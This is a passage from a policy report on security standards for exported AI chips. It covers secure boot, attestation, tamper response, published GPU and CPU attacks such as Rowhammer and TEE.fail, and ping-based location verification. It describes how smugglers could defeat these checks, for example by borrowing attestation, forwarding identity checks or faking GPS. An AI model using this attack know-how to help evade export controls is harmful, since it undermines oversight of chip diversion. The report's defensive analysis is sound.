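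Caliptra requires two signatures on its firmware, the manufacturer's and the owner's. This protects an honest owner if someone steals the manufacturer's signing key, but only if the chip's fuses hold a fingerprint of the owner's key. Otherwise, the chip takes the owner's key from the firmware file, and an attacker can supply both. Attestation would still show a verifier that the owner's key was unfamiliar. An export standard must never let the owner's signature replace the manufacturer's, since a smuggler could then sign any firmware as the chip's owner.

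A well-timed glitch can still defeat the signature check. CHIPS Alliance recommends making critical decisions more than once and monitoring the chip's voltage and surroundings. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that glitches against a single mechanism are usually unreliable. That unreliability offers less protection when the attacker owns the chip and can try repeatedly.

The obvious specification to cite is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-193. It describes how devices should protect their firmware, detect unauthorised changes and recover from attacks. The 2017 draft named graphics processors and management controllers among the devices it covered, so the specification suits a whole server. It requires the update mechanism to be "capable of preventing" unauthorised rollback to a flawed version. A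 manufacturer could meet that requirement but ship the chip with the feature turned off, so a law would have to require that it be on. MITRE, a research organisation that advises the US government, lists rollback protection as optional in its advice on firmware updates. A law that required only "secure updates" in line with industry practice might therefore not ensure rollback protection.

Firmware can tighten these rules only where the read-only code and fuses already exist, because an attacker who controls the first code to run can skip every later check.

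### Challenge and signature

Attestation lets a remote verifier learn whether the earlier controls worked. Caliptra uses the usual exchange, in which the chip signs a fresh random number from the verifier, but its signing key depends on the firmware now running. The chip returns the signature with a chain of certificates, in which the manufacturer certifies the factory identity, the factory identity certifies the owner-set identity, the owner-set identity certifies the first firmware, and the first firmware certifies the running firmware. The verifier has to check every certificate in the chain.

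The reply covers only the firmware running now. Data-centre operators like to update firmware without restarting, which can hide an earlier intrusion. Suppose version B has a flaw that lets an intruder in. One chip is updated from version A directly to C, and another goes through B first. Both now report C, but an intruder may have entered the second chip while it ran B and made changes that remain after the update.

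Caliptra therefore keeps a running record as well:

new record = hash(old record, latest measurement)

The two chips end up with different records because only one record includes B. The verifier asks for a log of the updates and uses it to recalculate the record. If the log omits B, the result does not match the record the chip signed, so the log needs no protection. The record resets whenever the chip restarts from cold.

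IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a draft on checking a server's main processor and GPUs together, warns that an attestation result describes only the moment of the check, and that adding a GPU afterwards breaks the assumptions behind it. A standard should therefore require chips to support attestation and set how often they must be able to perform it.

The natural specification for the messages is SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, published by the industry body DMTF. It gives devices from different manufacturers a common way to present certificates and signed measurements. The Open Compute Project (2023), a consortium that designs data-centre hardware, added an SPDM profile to its attestation requirements because servers had no standard, automated way to check the parts inside them. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* reports that new accelerators already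 support SPDM. Attestation may therefore need only a firmware update on a chip that has a protected device key, but without such a key, anyone could forge the signatures that the protocol carries.

### Debug ports

Most chips have a debug port, often based on the JTAG standard, that engineers use to diagnose faults. The port can give whoever connects to it direct access to registers and memory. If a smuggler can open it on a working chip, secure boot offers little protection.

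Caliptra allows the debug port to be opened, but before debugging starts, the chip clears its key store and replaces its device secret with a publicly known debugging value. It can return to the locked state only through a cold restart, when it reads its real secret from the fuses again. The chip also records its debug state in its certificates, so it can't pass for a locked chip while the port is open. A smuggler could use the port to study how the firmware runs but not to extract the key.

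The remaining risk is a glitch that opens the debug port without erasing the keys. A standard should also require the manufacturer to say who can authorise an unlock, since anyone who obtained a password shared across a product line could unlock every chip in it. Firmware can disable some debugging functions, but reliably erasing keys before the port opens requires hardware.

A law that cites Caliptra should name a finished release. The working text of revision 2.1 contains several reminders marked "FIXME" and is inconsistent about security states. Every undefined state is classed as insecure in one place, but reserved states are assumed to be secure in another.

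### Keeping memory private

Memory isolation stops one program from reading another's data on the same chip, and it is the main protection against a hostile tenant. Memory encryption protects data after it leaves the chip, when an attacker could read it by attaching a probe to the wires. Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from recording an encrypted block and putting it back later, so the chip also needs a way to recognise stale data, such as a counter.

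*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) uses the standard threat model for this kind of protection. It assumes that everything inside the chip is safe and that an attacker can read, alter or replay anything outside it, but it excludes power and electromagnetic analysis. A requirement for "encrypted memory" could therefore stop an attacker from reading data outside the chip with a probe, but it would not necessarily stop one who uses a probe to measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

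Isolation also depends on what else is in the server. Nvidia sells isolation as part of confidential computing, which shields a customer's work from the operator's software. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU feature needs a matching feature in the central processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control its own memory and refuse the host access regardless of what software the host runs. The Chip Security Act exempts ordinary central processors, so a standard that relied on them would have to apply to the complete server, which the Act covers.

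Some of these controls can come with new products. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every connection between them. Firmware can't add encryption that keeps up with those connections to chips that lack the circuits for it.

A chip security standard could cite *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification's requirements include isolation between users of shared AI chips and protection of models in storage, transit and use. However, the specification covers the whole platform, including backups, logs and user accounts. A chip standard could borrow only parts of it, because a chipmaker can't comply with rules about matters such as its customers'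 passwords.

Memory protection does very little against diversion, and it hides a smuggler's work as effectively as an honest customer's. The case for including it is that it would give buyers something they want in a standard that otherwise mostly serves the US government.

### When someone opens the package

Caliptra's threat model covers attacks made with the lid of the chip's package in place, including glitches, power analysis and pouring liquid nitrogen over the package, but excludes attacks that remove the lid. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures against glitches and power analysis but doesn't require them, and it leaves the physical design to each chipmaker. Two chips that both contain Caliptra could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker with a probe, so a law that said only "implement Caliptra" would not guarantee a consistent level of physical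 security.

Protection beyond the lid can provide tamper evidence or, more strongly, tamper response. Tamper evidence, such as a seal or a coating that breaks, shows an inspector that someone has been inside. Tamper response acts immediately, usually by erasing keys. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and a small supervising processor. If the enclosure's sensors detect an intrusion, it erases every secret, including the key that signs the chip's answers. It could also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently. The designers keep this system separate from the supervising processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

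For an export standard, erasing the keys should be enough. The chip would still compute, which avoids the argument over kill switches, but it could no longer respond to a location check, and the exporter would see that it had stopped responding. The obvious drawback is false alarms, since a clumsy repair could erase the identity of an honest customer's chip. The manufacturer would then need a way to recertify the chip without creating a service that smugglers could use.

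The enclosure is also hard to build. It has to let out the heat of a chip that may draw 700 watts or more, and its sensors need power while the chip is unplugged, which is when a smuggler would open the enclosure. CNAS argues that it does not have to be perfect, because an attack that is expensive or risks destroying the chip is a strong deterrent. The cost-per-chip formula supports this argument for smugglers who want thousands of working chips, but the argument is weaker for a state that wants to study just one.

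FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, is the usual reference here. Of its four levels, the second requires tamper evidence, the third adds measures that erase keys when someone opens a cover, and the fourth requires the module to detect penetration from any direction. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the standard's designers did not explicitly have state attackers in mind. The agenda calls for a new specification covering intrusion detection, erasure, hardened enclosures and defences against power and electromagnetic analysis. Citing estimates from leading firms, it says tamper resistance at that level would take 18 months to 4 years to develop.

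### Flaws found after the sale

Even a good design will have flaws that nobody notices until the chips are in use. The remaining control should therefore require the manufacturer, for a stated number of years, to publish a way for researchers to report flaws, fix the serious ones within a set time, and tell customers which versions are affected.

Parts of this already exist. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists Caliptra as its own numbering authority, so the project can issue the public identifiers that security teams use to track flaws. Thiergart and colleagues include a NIST control that requires developers to have a verifiable process for correcting flaws. The international standards ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 cover receiving and handling reports of flaws. None of these specifies how long support should last. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act generally sets a minimum of five years, which would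 be a sensible starting point for chips that stay in data centres about that long.

When a manufacturer publishes a flaw, honest data centres install the fix, but smugglers also learn which vulnerable version to keep. The manufacturer can reduce the damage by giving customers the fix before it publishes the details, and verifiers can then stop accepting the old version. Keeping flaws secret would be worse, because states look for them anyway and owners would have no reason to update.

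A support policy requires no new silicon, but it cannot fix flaws in a chip's read-only code. A standard should require the manufacturer to disclose any such flaw and let regulators stop relying on responses from the affected chip model.

### A sample baseline

The controls fall into three levels according to what manufacturers would have to change, and each level includes the one before it. The version below is one possible baseline.

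| | Level 1: firmware only | Level 2: next chip generation | Level 3: resistant to physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Signed firmware; attestation on request; outdated versions fail the check; debug functions off by default; flaw reporting and five years of fixes | Unique secret generated in the chip; rollback limit in fuses; keys erased before debugging; memory isolation and encrypted links; defences against glitches and power analysis | Enclosure that detects opening and erases keys; tests against laboratory attacks |
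| Main attackers answered | Remote intruder | Hostile tenant, most smugglers, some insiders | Well-equipped smugglers; states attacking many chips |
| Specifications to cite | NIST SP 800-193, SPDM, ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 | DICE, Caliptra or an equivalent, FIPS 140-3 | FIPS 140-3 as a starting point; a new specification for state attackers |
| Time needed | Months | One chip design cycle | 18 months to 4 years of development, then deployment |

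The main advantage of Level 1 is speed. It could fit the Chip Security Act's one-year timetable, requires no hardware changes, and could reach chips already abroad if their owners install updates. However, its security is limited by the chip's hardware. Level 1 would make existing security features mandatory on chips with a good root of trust, but the signatures it produced on other chips would have little value, and the standard should not give those chips the same status.

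Level 2 is the best candidate for a permanent minimum because it deals with the attacks that spread easily from one chip to thousands, and it adds very little circuitry. Bryankel gives the complete Caliptra subsystem as 1,640,145 logic gates. At the usual four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, or less than 0.01 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Timing is the real constraint, since Thiergart and colleagues stress that manufacturers must include such features before tapeout, the point when a finished design goes to the factory. The rule should therefore apply to designs that reach tapeout after a certain date. A rule based on date of sale could halt exports of chips that it is too late to redesign.

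A chip held by a determined smuggler would give responses that count as strong evidence only if it met Level 3. But Petrie and colleagues, who are confident that some version of their enclosure is feasible, concede that early versions may compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that it will take a further four years for such hardware to become widespread. Making Level 3 the minimum for all exports now would amount to an export ban. In the meantime, Commerce could define Level 3 by the protection a chip must achieve rather than by its design, using the estimates of attack costs that the Act already requires. For instance, a chip might qualify if independent testers find that extracting its key costs more than buying another chip.

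## How far today's chips would meet the minimum

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have most of the parts that the sample baseline requires. Whether they would pass is less clear, because Nvidia publishes little about how some of those parts work, and the owner can switch several of them off. This comparison covers Nvidia's Hopper family (which includes the H100, H200 and H20) and Blackwell family, because the diverted servers in the cases above all contained Nvidia chips. AMD and Google helped found the Caliptra project, but that does not show which protections a particular AMD Instinct chip or Google TPU contains. A regulator would have to examine each of those products separately, along with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems.

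### What Hopper and Blackwell provide

Nvidia added its protections over several generations. According to Nvidia, its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the V100. The Turing and Ampere generations added firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection attacks, such as voltage glitching. Hopper added an on-chip root of trust and attested boot. The A100, an Ampere chip just above the top export threshold, has neither. It can reject altered firmware, but it lacks the hardware to prove to an outsider what it is running.

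Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out how attestation operates on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The factory burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses, and only one security processor inside the GPU can use it. As in Caliptra, the key that signs the chip's reports depends on the chip's firmware. Each report contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings. The verifier follows five certificates back to Nvidia, checks with an Nvidia server whether any has been revoked, and gets the approved hashes from another Nvidia service.

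This is close to what the baseline requires, except that Nvidia decides which firmware passes. A government that relied on these reports for export control would want a say in when outdated firmware stops passing.

Most of the other protections are part of confidential computing. According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a GPU in this mode encrypts its traffic with the central processor, disables its JTAG debug port and limits the server's management controller to basic health information. When eight Hopper GPUs work together, the traffic between them remains unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts it. A Blackwell GPU also withholds its session keys until attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Even the H20 and H800, which Nvidia weakened for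 the Chinese market, have this mode, since Nvidia lists the firmware they need for it.

However, the owner decides whether to turn on confidential computing, and a smuggler has no reason to. A standard that gives a chip credit for a locked debug port should therefore require the lock in every mode.

In the table, "not stated" means that Nvidia's white paper does not address the point.

| Level | Requirement | Hopper | Blackwell |
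|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed firmware | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Attestation on request | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Outdated firmware fails the check | Depends on the verifier's approved list | Depends on the verifier's approved list |
| 1 | Debug functions off by default | Off in confidential mode; otherwise not stated | Off in confidential mode; otherwise not stated |
| 1 | Flaw reporting and five years of fixes | Reporting exists; support period not stated | Reporting exists; support period not stated |
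| 2 | Unique secret generated in the chip | Unique key in fuses; place of generation not stated | Key in fuses; place of generation not stated |
| 2 | Rollback limit in fuses | Resists rollback; method not stated | Resists rollback; method not stated |
| 2 | Keys erased before debugging | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2 | Memory isolation | Between programs; from the host only in confidential mode | Between programs; from the host only in confidential mode |
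| 2 | Encrypted links (confidential mode) | CPU to GPU | CPU to GPU and GPU to GPU |
| 2 | Defences against glitches and power analysis | Glitch defences since Ampere or earlier; power analysis not stated | Glitch defences since Ampere or earlier; power analysis not stated |
| 3 | Enclosure that detects opening and erases keys | Sophisticated physical attacks out of scope | Sophisticated physical attacks out of scope |

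Both families could probably reach Level 1 within months, mainly through stricter default settings and a promise of long-term support. Nvidia already has a process for handling security flaws, and it publicly credits outside researchers with finding many of those it disclosed in 2026.

Blackwell comes closer to Level 2 than Hopper, but a regulator could not certify either from the public documents. For example, the white paper lists software rollback among the attacks the design resists. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* adds that once a Hopper system using these security modes runs firmware 1.8.0 or later, rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported." That phrase could mean that fuses block the old version, or only that Nvidia won't help a customer who installs it.

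Gu and colleagues had the same difficulty and had to piece the design together from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's driver and a post on its developer forum. Nvidia's patents and an Nvidia talk differ on which internal processor handles attestation. The team also tried to read roughly 4.2 million locations in the H100's control registers, which hold the chip's settings and status. In confidential mode, 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what they all do.

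They did find some weaknesses. Nvidia encrypts the commands that pass between the driver and the GPU, but leaves some of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable and open to changes. A hostile host might use this to repeat, reorder or drop commands. These weaknesses don't break attestation, but they suggest that a regulator should require Nvidia to disclose the design to a testing laboratory, if not to the public.

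A genuine chip can also fail attestation. Nvidia warns that some Hopper GPUs failed attestation after repairing a faulty channel in their own memory, because older drivers could not handle the change. A newer driver fixed this. An export rule that treated every failed check as suspected diversion would have put honest customers under suspicion.

### Flaws in the software around the chip

Some of the most serious recent failures were in software that runs alongside the chip. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs. A container is a software package that is supposed to keep one customer's software separate from everything else on a server. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an attacker who could run a malicious container on a shared server could take full control of the server and potentially access other customers'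 data. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, and Nvidia fixed it in 1.17.8, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025).

A chip with every control in the baseline would still have been exposed. The GPU's firmware was genuine, so attestation would not have detected a problem. The requirement to report and fix flaws would have applied only if the standard covered the software that Nvidia supplies with its chips. Whoever drafts the standard has to decide whether to cover that software, because such flaws are common. In a single week of August 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued two notices, *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) and *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), about flaws in Nvidia products, including its software for serving AI models, running network switches and managing networks.

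Management controllers raise a similar problem. In March 2025 AMI, whose controller firmware many server makers use, released a fix for a flaw, CVE-2024-54085. An attacker who could reach the controller over the network could bypass its login, control the server and install malicious firmware. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later listed the flaw as exploited. Server makers had to adapt AMI's fix to their own products, so some owners waited longer than others.

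A standard for chips alone would not have covered this flaw. A standard for complete servers could require the controller to reject unsigned firmware, which would limit what an intruder could leave behind but would not fix the login flaw. Confidential mode would help somewhat because the GPU blocks the controller's access to customers' data, but the intruder could still turn the machine off.

Signature checks can fail too. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, reports that Google found an insecure hash in AMD's check on microcode, the low-level code inside a central processor, so an attacker with administrator rights could load malicious microcode that the processor accepted as AMD's own. AMD has issued fixes, but even the flawed processors would have met a rule requiring only "signed firmware", because they did check signatures. A standard could have prevented the failure by naming approved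 algorithms and requiring independent tests of how manufacturers used them.

### Corrupting the GPU's memory

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips. Reading one row of cells very rapidly can disturb the neighbouring rows and change their data. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on a GPU. That first test changed eight bits on an Nvidia RTX A6000, which was enough to make AI models less accurate.

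In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) then used such errors to take full control of the host machine, starting with only an ordinary user's permission to run programs on the GPU. They also read other users' cryptographic keys and AI model weights, and cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero.

The attack relied on the GPU's error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs small memory errors, being off. This was realistic, since the team found two cloud companies that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. Turning ECC on can slow a card by up to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of its memory. At the time, a standard could have prevented the attack with a single requirement that ECC be on.

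Turning on ECC is no longer enough. The attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 500 times as many errors as the best earlier attack, sometimes more than ECC could repair. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attacker needed about four days of preparation and then less than two minutes to gain control of the GPU's memory. The team found 27 errors that an attacker could use. A server's IOMMU restricts the host memory a device can reach, and for 26 of the errors, the demonstrated route to the host required it to be off. The remaining one worked with it on.

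According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, Nvidia recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware. Nvidia's advice would block most but not all of the routes that GPUThor describes.

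The attacks may not apply to the chips that matter most for export control. The four vulnerable models use GDDR6 memory, and Nvidia sells them mainly for workstations, so the Chip Security Act might not cover them. Nvidia's main data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in the same package. GPUHammer found no errors on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, both of which use HBM.

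But it is too early to treat HBM as immune. The A100 and A30 are older chips, and neither team reports testing an H100 or a Blackwell chip. According to GPUBreach, Nvidia's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell as possibly affected. Newer server chips also rely on error correction of similar strength, so an attack that caused enough errors in HBM might defeat it in the same way.

A chip could have every Level 2 control on paper and still be vulnerable to Rowhammer, because the attack changes data in memory, not the firmware. Secure boot would work normally, and the chip's attestation would be accurate. The standard should therefore define memory isolation by its result, that one user cannot read or alter another's memory, and require testers to try the published attacks.

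### TEE.fail and the borrowed attestation

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on the central processors that Nvidia's confidential computing depends on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a small device between a memory module and its slot to watch the encrypted traffic. Current Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. The researchers used this repetition to recover secret keys.

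The attackers needed physical access and control of the operating system. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign false statements that a computer was protected. They also presented the attestation of an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's checks while running GPU work without protection.

The attack used a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU and did not extract a key from it. The central processor's claim about which machine the GPU belonged to was false. A standard should therefore require the GPU to sign anything important itself, and the verifier should not rely on the central processor to identify the GPU installed in the server.

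Intel told the team that no microcode update could change the memory encryption on current processors, so owners can't install a fix. Intel and AMD regard such attacks as out of scope and expect customers to choose a data centre they trust. Schneier (2025) disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

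Intel and AMD can point to their documents, which did not promise full protection from physical attack. Nvidia is in a weaker position because its white paper, updated two months before TEE.fail appeared, lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and mentions devices inserted into the memory connection. Nvidia left that protection to Intel and AMD, which had not promised to provide it. A standard for the complete server would have assigned responsibility for that protection.

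The attack also shows how quickly the meaning of "basic" can change. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. Drafters who define physical attacks by a cost threshold will need to update it regularly.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Most of these attacks would be of little use to a smuggler. The container flaw and the Rowhammer attacks let a guest take control of a host, but the smuggler already controls the host. To fool a location check, the smuggler would want the GPU's device key or a way to load altered firmware. None of the attacks described here yielded either one on a Hopper or Blackwell chip.

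That is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence that the chips would resist attack. Most of this research looks for ways to steal cloud customers' data, which is a different goal. Nvidia does not design its chips to stop sophisticated physical attacks, and Gu and colleagues did not study opening the chip's package. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-resourced state.

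The packaging offers some protection. A GPU's HBM is inside the package, so there is no slot for a device like the one used in TEE.fail, and Gu and colleagues consider it very likely that opening the package would destroy the chip. A smuggler with thousands of chips could sacrifice a few while learning to open the package safely, but would then have to extract each chip's key separately.

The central processor is a much easier target, because a smuggler could use one stolen Intel key to sign false statements for any number of machines until Intel revokes it. $1,000 of equipment, spread over the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case, costs about 42 cents per chip, not counting labour. A location check that depended on the processor's attestation would therefore be very cheap to defeat.

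Security fixes also protect less when the attacker has the chip. An honest cloud company will install the patched container software, turn on ECC and check its IOMMU settings. A smuggler can skip these steps and keep old firmware if it has a useful flaw. An update affects the smuggler only if the verifier stops accepting the old version.

According to Chuang and colleagues, some organisations that relied on confidential computing have responded to TEE.fail by accepting an attestation only if the machine is in a data centre they consider physically secure. An export regulator would instead need to trust the chip's attestation to learn where the chip is. Until chips can protect their keys from their owners, the regulator may have to send inspectors to some sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready.

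## Verifying where a chip is

A signature shows which chip replied, but not where it was. The chip's own report of its position is unreliable, because a smuggler controls the building it is in and can feed it a false position. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals also often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. An internet address is no better as evidence, since anyone can hide one behind a virtual private network.

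Most proposals therefore time a signal instead, a method called delay-based or ping-based verification. It works because a smuggler cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

### Timing the reply

A landmark server, the trusted computer at a known place, checks a chip in four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result.
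3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be random, because a smuggler who could predict it could have the chip sign it in advance and store the signed number on a computer next to the landmark.

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so

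greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

or 100 km for every millisecond on the timer. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a correct reply in 2 ms. The chip must be within 200 km, an area that takes in Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor and some Indonesian islands. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there could not reply in under about 26 ms, even over a perfectly straight cable.

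A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a packet that went from Moscow to New York through Stockholm and Munich, travelling 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. It also gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, which is long enough for a reply to have come from anywhere on Earth. The average it gives for Seoul and Bratislava, which are nine times as far apart, is about the same.

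Congestion can only lengthen a round trip beyond its physical minimum, so a landmark should send several challenges and keep the fastest reply. An undated and unsigned implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 in a row. Using several landmarks narrows the area further. Each landmark's fastest reply places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

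IAPS worked through an example using measured internet delays and a landmark in Osaka. The round trip to Tokyo took about 9.3 ms, which means a chip there must be within 933 km of Osaka. The nearest Chinese territory is about 960 km away, so this narrowly rules out China. The round trip to Shanghai took about 48.5 ms, which places a chip there within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes both Japan and much of China. The regulator could not conclude that the second chip was in China, only that its owner had not shown it was elsewhere. A landmark in Tokyo would have given the first result a much wider margin.

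IAPS estimates that several dozen landmarks would cover the world. Each continent far from China and Russia would need only a few, while East Asia would need roughly one per major city. Verification is hardest near borders. Central Seoul is only about 50 km from North Korea, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within about 0.5 ms to show that it is not across the border. Delays inside the data centre could easily take that long.

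### Who is really answering

The calculation gives the distance to the machine that replied, which may not be the chip. An ordinary computer in Singapore with a copy of a Shenzhen chip's signing key can answer for that chip in 2 ms, and it could hold the keys of thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue for location checks.

Location verification depends on the unique keys, locked debug ports and signed firmware in the minimum standard. Without those controls, a landmark network could report that every exported chip was where it should be even though many were in China.

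A smuggler may not need the key if the check is badly designed. A GPU usually can't run its own internet connection, so the server's central processor handles it. Suppose the landmark confirms the GPU's identity once and then times ordinary pings to the server. The smuggler could leave the server in Singapore to answer the pings and forward the identity check to a GPU in Shenzhen. TEE.fail describes a similar attack, in which the attackers passed off a GPU in another computer as their own. Under the unsigned plan, the central processor should only relay messages that the GPU has signed. To stop the forwarding trick, a standard should also require the timed reply to depend on a secret inside the GPU.

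That requirement makes the location estimate less precise, because the timer keeps running while the GPU computes its signature. If signing took 20 ms, a 2 ms reply would become a 22 ms reply, and the circle's radius would grow from 200 km to 2,200 km. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, provided the smuggler could not make the chip sign faster. A better option is for the GPU and the landmark to agree on a temporary secret beforehand, so that the timed part includes only a quick calculation. Signed firmware is important here too, because altered firmware could copy the temporary secret to another machine.

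Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, assume that someone holding a chip may be able to extract its key, so they propose identifying each GPU by distinctive features of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. Larger fleets would be harder. If one chip in 10,000 resembled a given GPU, a fleet of 100,000 would contain about ten lookalikes. Fingerprints could become a useful second check, but it is too early to base a rule on them.

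### Adding and removing delay

A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply by holding it or sending it by a longer route, which makes the chip look farther away. This can mislead a system that tries to pinpoint the chip. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers could shift a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

Export control usually requires knowing only whether the chip could be in China. The landmark can set a fixed limit on reply time, such as 10 ms for a chip that belongs near Singapore, and treat any slower reply as a failure to rule out China. Adding delay then doesn't help a smuggler and draws more attention to the chip.

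Sources disagree about whether a smuggler can make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper co-written by GeoComply, which sells location technology, calls this physically impossible. IAPS warns that a smuggler could do it with dark fibre, which is private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Both are right, because the answer depends on how the landmark converts delay into distance. Dark fibre can make the chip look closer if the calculation allows for ordinary internet delays. If the calculation assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light in fibre, dark fibre only brings the real delay closer to the minimum, and a chip in Shenzhen still can't answer a landmark in Singapore in under 26 ms.

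But assuming that signals travel at the physical speed limit produces large circles, so many designs use a tighter estimate based on how fast ordinary traffic travels. The unsigned plan recommends timing the landmarks against each other and drawing a curve that covers about 95 per cent of the results. In roughly one case in 20, a server is farther away than the curve allows. A smuggler with an unusually fast connection could also be farther away than the curve allows. The physical limit is safer for a rule aimed at people who cheat, even though it requires more landmarks.

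Radio and laser links through air or space can carry signals faster than 200 km per millisecond, approaching 300. At that speed, the minimum round-trip time between Shenzhen and Singapore falls from 26 ms to about 17 ms, which is still far too slow to imitate a local chip. In the Tokyo example, however, the circle grows from 933 km to about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. IAPS applied the higher speed to real measurements and expects that chips in their permitted locations would often fail verification, perhaps more than half the time.

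Dark fibre is most useful over short distances across a border. IAPS gives the example of a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, but running about 100 km away in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. The difference in delay is only 1 ms, and leasing the cable would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. The smuggler would also need chips registered in Gdansk, which are much harder to obtain if regulators keep a register of where each chip belongs.

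An intruder who takes over a landmark can simply report false times. According to IAPS, manipulating a third of the landmarks in one study shifted a target's estimated position by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a protocol that uses signed pings and a more robust calculation to tolerate a large share of dishonest participants. GeoComply suggests having landmarks regularly time each other.

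The rule for passing matters just as much, because if a fast reply to any single landmark were enough, an intruder who controlled one landmark could clear every chip in the world. Requiring two separately managed landmarks to agree would make this attack much harder. Keeping landmarks out of China would also be wise, because the authorities there could get at the hardware.

### Chips that cannot answer

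A timed check needs a chip that has power and a network connection, and many chips lack one or both. Air-gapped machines, which their operators keep off the internet, can't answer an outside landmark. An inspector could bring a small landmark into the building and run the check over a local cable, but an inspector on site could already confirm the chips' location in person. Ordinary data centres are easier to check, but their firewalls usually block unfamiliar pings, so their owners would have to let the landmarks' pings through.

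Chips in transit or storage are a larger gap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the method gives little visibility between export and installation. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go on to mainland China. Landmarks could not time these chips while they were in storage, whatever their legal status.

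Without a deadline for replies, a smuggler could avoid the check by never connecting the chips in the approved country. Regulators can partly fix this by setting one. If the exporter knows that 500 chips left for Jakarta on 1 March, it can expect 500 signed replies from Jakarta within, say, 90 days. A missing reply would need explaining, though it would not show where the chip went.

US authorities have also placed location trackers in selected shipments, according to Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. People in the supply chain said the devices were typically hidden in the packaging of servers from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. Reuters could not establish how often authorities have done this. A tracker in the packaging works in transit, when the chip can't respond, but it is no longer evidence of where the chips are once someone unpacks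 the server.

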